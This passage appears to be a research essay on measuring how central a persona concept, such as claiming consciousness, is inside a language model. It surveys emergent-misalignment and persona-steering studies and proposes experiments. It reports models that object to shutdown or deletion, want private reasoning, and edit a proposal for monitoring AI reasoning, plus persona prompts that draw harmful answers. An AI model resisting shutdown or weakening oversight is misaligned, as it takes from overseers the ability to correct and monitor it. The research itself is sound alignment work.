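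| Antisocial personalities; narrow fine-tuning | Stated preferences | Untouched models | A harmless personality |
| Harmful adviser or coder; harmful answers | Advice, with or without a matching self-description | Untouched model | Sound advice on the same subjects |
| Unsafe or sycophantic adviser; answers in character | Advice and flattery on new subjects | Other training settings | A harmless character |
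| Risk-averse agent; answers about uncertain choices | Choices between gambles | Untouched model, other risk attitudes, mineral hall | More arbitrary identities and more runs |

Behaviour changed most where the training data contained similar behaviour. The risk-averse copies were trained on choices involving risk, and the harmful advisers on examples of harmful advice. These results show that a trained character's behaviour can extend to new formats and subjects. They are weaker evidence that a self-description alone can produce decisions.

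Training that supplied only a self-description or a belief mostly changed what models said. The moral-persons model behaved normally on work tasks, and training models to claim consciousness before harmful training changed how they rated themselves but hardly changed how often they did harm. The best counterexample is still the GPT-4.1 model trained to claim consciousness, which edited the monitoring proposal when invited to. Few of these experiments tested decisions, and the one that produced Maria didn't, so we don't know whether that identity affected the model's decisions.

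Only one of the eight studies in the table trained an arbitrary identity as a comparison, and it used just one such identity. The toaster is a second, but no one has given both the same test. The mineral-hall description is published in full, so researchers could train a copy of GPT-4.1 on it and ask that copy, too, what it would add to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning.

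## Measuring how central a persona concept is in a model

Giving the conscious-claiming GPT-4.1 and a mineral-hall copy the same monitoring proposal to edit would show which identity changes that decision more. The reader who suggested a capitalist, a communist and a Martian in a comment on *Consciousness Cluster* also wanted to know whether "conscious agent" is a central concept in the model. A concept's centrality is how much else in the model's self-description, preferences and decisions depends on it. Comparing identities gives some evidence about centrality, but other methods measure it more directly.

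### What a communist and a Martian could reveal about consciousness

The comparison could have four results.

| Conscious identity changes decisions | Communist, capitalist and Martian change decisions | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Claiming to be conscious affects more than other identities do |
| Yes | Yes | Identity claims in general run deep |
| No | Yes | Consciousness matters less than other identities |
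| No | No | Identities mostly change how the model talks |

Only the first row supports the idea that consciousness is special, although the reader mentioned earlier would have counted the second row as support too. Suppose the conscious copy adds privacy clauses in 25% more trials than the untouched model, and the other three copies add them in 22%, 24% and 26% more. The conscious identity clearly affects decisions, but its specific shift, measured against the average of the other three, is 1 point.

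One version of the reader's inference might still work. Communists, capitalists and fictional Martians all have experiences and aims, so a model given any of these identities might infer that it is now a conscious agent, and that inference might explain why its decisions change. Researchers could test this by training a copy of the model to describe itself as a Martian that feels nothing. If this copy kept its Martian vocabulary but made the same decisions as the original model, the second row would support centrality after all.

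To compare identities fairly, a test of centrality also needs a broad set of decisions that weren't chosen with one identity in mind. A communist, for example, has no obvious view on most of the 20 preferences that Chua and colleagues tested.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, comes closest to this. In its experiments, the model chooses which of two tasks to carry out, and the tasks include ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Aura, the persona that claims subjective experience, made choices much like those of a persona prompted to be a poet, with a correlation of 0.79 between their preferences. On this evidence, claiming experience doesn't produce an unusual set of task preferences. But Aura's prompt also describes it as enjoying philosophical reflection and feeling diminished by rote formatting, so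 some of the agreement may come from those stated tastes. A version that claimed experience and listed no tastes would be a better test.

The same reader proposed two other tests that address centrality more directly. One checks whether parts of the consciousness cluster can appear separately or always appear together. The other checks whether the model's internal activity shifts consistently.

### Where the Assistant lies among 275 roles

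A model's internal activity can show how similar one persona is to others. Lu and colleagues mapped the personas of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps.

1. They asked the model 240 questions under each role's five prompts, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role.
2. They discarded responses that the judge model rated as out of role, and kept a role only if at least ten responses were fully in role or at least ten were partly so.
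3. They averaged the model's activations over every word of the remaining responses. The result is a role vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Responses fully in role and partly in role gave separate vectors, for a total of 377 to 463 per model.
4. They subtracted the average of all the vectors and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Each direction is called a component.

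Between 4 and 19 components were enough to account for 70% of the variation among roles. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

The researchers then located the default Assistant by averaging its activations on the same questions. They measured its distance from the nearer end of the range of roles on each component, as a fraction of that range. An average role would score near 0.5, and the most extreme role would score 0. The Assistant scored 0.03 on the first component, an extreme position, and a fairly ordinary 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine.

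The Assistant Axis, a simpler version of the first component, is the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the vectors for roles the model fully adopted. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the pirate is at (2, 6), the ghost at (1, 2) and the lawyer at (6, 4), which average (3, 4). If the Assistant is at (8, 5), the axis is (5, 1). The lawyer is closest to the Assistant along this axis, and the ghost is furthest away. Lu and colleagues recommend this calculation for other models because the first component might not always separate the Assistant from the other roles.

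Researchers could find the position of "an AI that says it is conscious" in the same way, by adding it to the list of roles. This would show which characters it resembles and could help explain a result like Aura's similarity to the poet.

### Why position and explained variance are not centrality

A persona can be in the middle of this map without anything depending on it. A "generalist" role, for example, might lie near the average of the other roles because it has no strong features. An extreme position doesn't show that a persona is important either, because positions depend on which roles are on the list. If the list had contained 200 accountants and no ghosts, the Assistant might have been much closer to the middle.

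The share of variation that a component explains is just as easy to misread. Role vectors average over every word of a response, so they reflect vocabulary and tone as well as values. A component that separates theatrical prose from businesslike prose could explain a lot of variation and still have no effect on how the model divides a budget.

The problem is more serious for consciousness, because principal component analysis detects only what differs between roles, and nearly all the human characters on such a list are conscious. A model might base much of each character's behaviour on the assumption that the character has experiences, but an assumption shared by almost every role adds almost nothing to the variation, so the analysis could miss it.

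Lu and colleagues also measured how well position predicts behaviour. They had Qwen answer one question in a role and then gave it a harmful request. Its answers tended to be more harmful when its position was further from the Assistant. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. The demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, although the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

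### Pushing a model along a direction

Steering gives better evidence, because it shows whether changing a model's activity along a direction changes its behavior. Lu and colleagues took 50 roles that models usually play while still admitting to being an AI. When they steered Qwen away from the Assistant while it played an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

They also tested decisions, using prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts obtained harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests alone. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. The researchers then developed a gentler method, which changes an activation h only when it moves too far from the Assistant along the axis v:

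h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis and τ is the minimum position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the bracket contains −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, enforcing this minimum reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

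Activity along the Assistant Axis therefore affects some decisions as well as style. But the axis contains everything that distinguishes the Assistant from the average role, including a sober tone, a habit of refusing harmful requests and a description of itself as an AI. The experiment can't show which of these prevents the harmful answers, so it doesn't test how much the model's behavior depends on its belief that it is an AI.

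### One direction that changes choices under six personas

A direction can affect decisions strongly without representing any persona. Gilg and colleagues gave each task a score based on how often Gemma-3-27B chose it over others. They then looked for weights w that predict the score from the model's activations x:

predicted score = w · x + b

The weights form a direction, which they call the preference vector. To test it, they had the model choose between two new tasks while they added the vector to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it from those on the other's. They did this under six personas, including Aura, a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist named Damien Kross. On average, the probability that the model chose a given task rose from about 0.05 when they subtracted the vector at full strength to about 0.95 when they added it at full strength. At that strength, the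 vector was only 6% of the typical size of an activation. Under the default Assistant, a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

These were real choices, since the model then did the task it chose. The researchers derived the vector from the Assistant persona alone, but it could also make the sadist persona choose harmless tasks. The personas seem to share some mechanism for comparing options and to differ in which options they rate highly. A strong effect from this vector therefore can't be used to measure how central any one persona is.

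It is more useful to compare how identities change the ratings. Gilg and colleagues measured the vector's response while the model carried out harmful and harmless tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the Assistant and 1.15 higher under the sadist. Under Aura, harmful tasks still scored lower, but the gap was smaller than under the Assistant. At least with these two prompts, claiming an inner life changed the model's rating of harm less than playing a cruel character did.

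The findings may not hold for other models or for trained identities. Steering had no comparable effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers fine-tuned that model to be a sadist, the Assistant's preference vector no longer predicted its choices (r = −0.10), whereas such correlations between Gemma's prompted personas were typically 0.4 to 0.7. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the vector on a model trained to claim consciousness. The researchers also found several directions at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences, so the preference vector isn't unique.

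### The misaligned-persona feature

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a direction more closely tied to a type of character. The researchers found it using a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model underlying GPT-4o, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones.

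The pattern mentioned earlier, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, stood out. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less harmful. The reduction was nearly complete for a model trained on insecure code but only partial for one trained on bad legal information. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, call this pattern a toxic persona feature and report that it can predict whether a model will become misaligned.

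This is good evidence that many harmful behaviours depend on something like a shared character. It fits the view in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), drawn from work on persona vectors, that some directions organise whole profiles of dispositions and let a model select a persona easily. If "conscious agent" worked this way, researchers should be able to find a feature that becomes more active in Chua's conscious-claiming models but not in the toaster copy. Subtracting it should then weaken the objections to shutdown and the wish for privacy, as well as the claim to be conscious.

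Steering is a crude method, and OpenAI's steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly. How easily misalignment can be reversed is also an unreliable guide to how central a persona concept is. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment to zero, which might suggest that a single central concept controls it. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

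### A random direction as the arbitrary comparison

Steering experiments need a comparison condition that serves the same purpose as an arbitrary identity like the toaster. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used several in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They calculated a persona direction from one fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-32B by subtracting the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. They then added this direction to another copy that shared only its pretraining with the first.

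| Direction added | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55% |
| Random, same strength | 0.90% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, same strength | 0.38% |
| Misaligned persona | 3.55% |

The random direction serves as the arbitrary identity, and subtracting its result from the persona direction's leaves about 2.7 points. Across three further training runs, the persona direction averaged 2.83% and random directions about 1.1%, a smaller but consistent difference of about 1.7 points. The sentiment direction is the stricter comparison because it represents a concept in the model. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to represent one, so comparing against it rules out little besides damage to the model.

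Removing a direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. In a copy trained on bad medical advice, removing the copy's own persona direction roughly halved misaligned answers, from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%. Removing the insecure-code copy's persona direction instead didn't eliminate the behaviour, so the two kinds of training don't rely on quite the same persona.

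Removal during training is harder to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. The removed set doesn't seem to be mainly about tone, since 82% of it lay outside a similar set built from differences in style. But when Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the persona direction while training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Pushing in random directions did not raise it.

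The difference may come from the method. Removing the directions makes them unavailable, but training can adjust the parameters to counteract a steady push in one direction, and that adjustment remains when the push stops. Anyone who suppresses consciousness during training to measure how central it is could get the same kind of rebound, and might wrongly conclude that the wish for privacy doesn't depend on consciousness.

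The two studies also differ on how much harmful personas have in common. The first found one common core across four subjects, while Drake and Eberstadt found substantial overlap between insecure code and bad medical advice but little between the other pairs. Each study used a single family of models, and they built their directions differently.

### How the whole set of personas moves after training

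Researchers can also look for centrality by mapping a model's personas before and after training it on one character. If only the Assistant moved on the map, the change would be local, but if other personas such as the pirate, the lawyer and the ghost moved with it, training would have changed something they share.

In one set of experiments on several families of models, narrow harmful training moved nearly all the role vectors in roughly the same direction. The same thing happened in a comparison model that stayed well behaved after narrow training, so the common movement seems to be an effect of retraining rather than evidence of a deep change. Within each family, however, the further the Assistant's vector moved relative to the typical role's, the more misaligned the model was, though only the Qwen family had enough trained copies for a meaningful statistical test.

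Studies disagree on whether training makes the personas more or less varied. In those experiments, the role vectors spread over more dimensions after training, including in the well-behaved models. Costa and Vicente instead found a loss of dimensions in Qwen3-235B, and they argue that harmful training erodes the representations a model uses to tell personas apart. The studies used different models, roles and training methods, so it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

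Researchers should map all 275 roles in the original model, the copy trained to claim consciousness, and several copies trained on arbitrary identities, such as the toaster and the mineral hall. They should then look for shifts in the roles' positions that appear in the consciousness-claiming copy but not in the arbitrary ones. If the consciousness-claiming copy also began to object to deletion when playing a pirate, that would suggest the training had changed more than the Assistant persona.

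### The reverse experiment

None of these measurements shows which claims depend on which. Claims about consciousness, survival and privacy could change together because the claims about consciousness support the other two, or because all three belong to a familiar type of character and any one of them evokes the others.

Chua suggested an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train a model to value the privacy of its reasoning, or to protect its persona, and then ask whether it is conscious. This reverses the original experiment, which trained a model to say it is conscious and then measured its wish for privacy. The new training answers would have to avoid mentioning feelings, just as the original 600 answers avoided mentioning the preferences under test.

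If the model has only applied its old moral views to itself, training it to claim consciousness should affect its stated desire for privacy more than the reverse. A conscious being has a claim to privacy, but someone can want privacy for many reasons unrelated to consciousness, such as protecting trade secrets. If training selects a whole character, the two effects should be closer in strength, because in most fiction an AI that guards its thoughts also has an inner life.

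The reverse experiment also needs an arbitrary comparison. Training a model to value privacy gives it practice in expressing wishes, which alone might make it more likely to claim feelings. Researchers could train another copy to want something irrelevant, such as longer file names, just as strongly. They would then attribute to valuing privacy only the claims of consciousness that the privacy copy makes beyond those the other copy makes.

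### A formula for dependence

In 1998 the psychologists Steven Sloman, Bradley Love and Woo-kyoung Ahn published a model of why some features matter more than others to a concept. Wings matter more than colour to our idea of a bird, for example, because flying and nesting in trees depend on them. In their model, a feature is central to the extent that other features depend on it, and it gains more from supporting a central feature than a minor one. The formula is

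c_i = Σ_j d_ij c_j (up to scale)

where c_i is the centrality of feature i and d_ij is how strongly feature j depends on it. "Up to scale" means that only the ratios between centralities matter, so one can set the largest to 1.

Applying this formula to a language model's claims about itself is a proposal, not an established method. Researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each claim and measure how much the other claims changed, as a share of the change in the trained claim. If training a model to claim consciousness raised that claim by 80 points and its stated wish to persist by 48, d would be 48/80 = 0.6. Here is an invented case with three claims.

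| Claim trained | Effect on consciousness | Effect on persistence | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am conscious" | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "I want to persist" | 0.2 | – | 0.1 |
| "I want private reasoning" | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

The simplest measure is the sum of each row, which gives 1.1, 0.3 and 0.2, or 1, 0.27 and 0.18 after dividing by the largest. The formula also weights each effect by the centrality of the claim it changes. Since these centralities are unknown, one starts with equal values, calculates the weighted sums, rescales them and repeats until they stop changing. The results are about 1 for consciousness, 0.50 for persistence and 0.32 for privacy.

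One can check this by putting the answers back into the formula:

- Consciousness: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.32 ≈ 0.463
- Persistence: 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.32 ≈ 0.232
- Privacy: 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.50 ≈ 0.150

The sums use unrounded centralities. Dividing all three by 0.463 gives back 1, 0.50 and 0.32. Persistence scores better here than in the simple sums because it has some effect on consciousness, which affects everything else.

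Arbitrary identities matter for this calculation too. Suppose that training a model to make any new claim about itself, such as that it runs on a toaster, raises each of the three claims by 0.1 on the same scale. Subtracting 0.1 from every entry lowers persistence only slightly, to 0.45, but lowers privacy to zero. The modest role that privacy seemed to play was entirely an effect of learning a new self-description.

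The list of claims can also distort the result. If researchers split persistence into "I don't want to be shut down" and "I don't want to be deleted", each would strongly affect the other because they are nearly the same claim. If the effect between them is 0.9 and everything else stays as in the table, the centrality of each is 0.87 instead of 0.50, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore count near-duplicates as one claim and settle on the list before training.

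A third difficulty is that training measures total effects, including indirect ones. Part of the 0.5 by which consciousness moves privacy may come through persistence, roughly 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The formula counts that part again when it credits consciousness for its effect on persistence. This hardly matters with such small numbers, but it could in a tightly connected cluster. The proposal also assumes that a claim's effect grows in proportion to how firmly the model has learned it, so every copy should learn its own claim about equally firmly.

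Consciousness ranked first on a list of three, but a claim to be a communist might score just as highly on a list that included property, work and fairness. To test whether the centrality of consciousness is unusual, researchers could build a similar list for each of nineteen arbitrary identities and apply the rank test.

### What it costs to keep a claim separate

The last measure starts from the opposite end. If much else depends on a claim, it should be hard to train the claim into a model without changing anything else. Researchers could train two copies on the same 600 answers. One would train freely. The other would also pay a penalty whenever its answers to unrelated questions moved away from the original model's:

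loss = −(average ln p on the training answers) + β · KL(new model‖original model on other questions)

The first term is small when the model gives the training answers a high probability. The second is the KL divergence described earlier, and β sets its weight. The cost of separation is how much higher the first term is for the penalised copy than for the unpenalised one after the same amount of training.

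In an invented example, the free copy reaches a loss of 0.20 on the claim to be conscious, which means it gives each word of the training answers a typical probability of 82%. The penalised copy reaches 0.35, or 70%. For the toaster claim, the losses are 0.22 and 0.24. Learning the claim separately raises the loss by 0.15 for consciousness and 0.02 for the toaster, so the claim to be conscious would be much harder to learn by itself. The toaster comparison is necessary because a penalty makes any claim somewhat harder to learn.

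Research on emergent misalignment suggests that models can fit narrow training data less closely when they confine the trained behaviour to its subject. Drake and Eberstadt cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which models fitted narrow harmful data more closely by misbehaving everywhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that fit the data equally well while staying better aligned on other subjects. This agrees with Soligo's result, though it doesn't rule out such a solution. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so widely.

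How often a model gives misaligned answers also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the parameters fixed and trains a small addition. The addition's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

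| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

A model trained to write insecure code with full fine-tuning misbehaved almost nowhere else. When LoRA was used instead, the misbehaviour spread beyond code, at a rate that fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure code separately, so training takes the easier route of strengthening a persona that already exists. Training on bad medical advice led to wider misbehaviour with both methods, perhaps because such advice is already close to that persona.

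Whether a claim can be separated from other traits may therefore depend on the training method. If researchers used only low-rank training and found that models trained to claim consciousness always expressed a wish for privacy too, the cause could be the method rather than how central consciousness is in the model. They would need to repeat the test with full fine-tuning and train the arbitrary identities with both methods.

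Drake and Eberstadt also describe a quicker test that requires no extra training. They pushed the model slightly towards the misaligned persona and measured how its loss on the training answers changed. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so moving towards the persona made the answers easier to predict. It was −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. Much of the effect is evidently common to both kinds of code, which a comparison with the random direction alone would have hidden. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was almost zero, because the model could then fit the data without the persona.

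The same test would suit the conscious-claiming model, though an open model such as Qwen3-30B would have to stand in for GPT-4.1 because the test requires access to activations. Researchers could build a direction for wanting to survive, steer the open model along it before any fine-tuning, and measure whether the 600 answers about consciousness, which never mention survival, become more likely. If their likelihood rose more than that of the toaster answers, the model would already associate claiming consciousness with wanting to survive, so training it to do the first would pull it towards the second.

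### Choosing a measure

Dependence and separability fit the definition of centrality best, but they also take the most work, since every claim and every arbitrary identity needs its own trained copies. Position and steering take less work and can help researchers decide which claims are worth training.

| Measure | What it needs | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of identities | Several arbitrary identities and a broad set of decisions | Other identities may also imply consciousness, or the outcomes may favour the target |
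| Position among roles | Activations for many roles | The position depends on the list, and similarity is not dependence |
| Explained variance | The same role vectors | Style can dominate, and a feature shared by every role doesn't appear |
| Steering or removing a direction | Access to activations, with random and meaningful comparison directions | The direction may mix several concepts, and training can compensate for a push |
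| Movement of all personas after training | Role vectors before and after, for target and arbitrary copies | Retraining of any kind may move every persona |
| Dependence between claims | One trained copy per claim, equally well learned, and several arbitrary copies | Near-duplicate claims inflate one another, and indirect effects count twice |
| Cost of separation | Free and penalised copies for each claim, with more than one training method | A method with little capacity can make a separable claim look inseparable |
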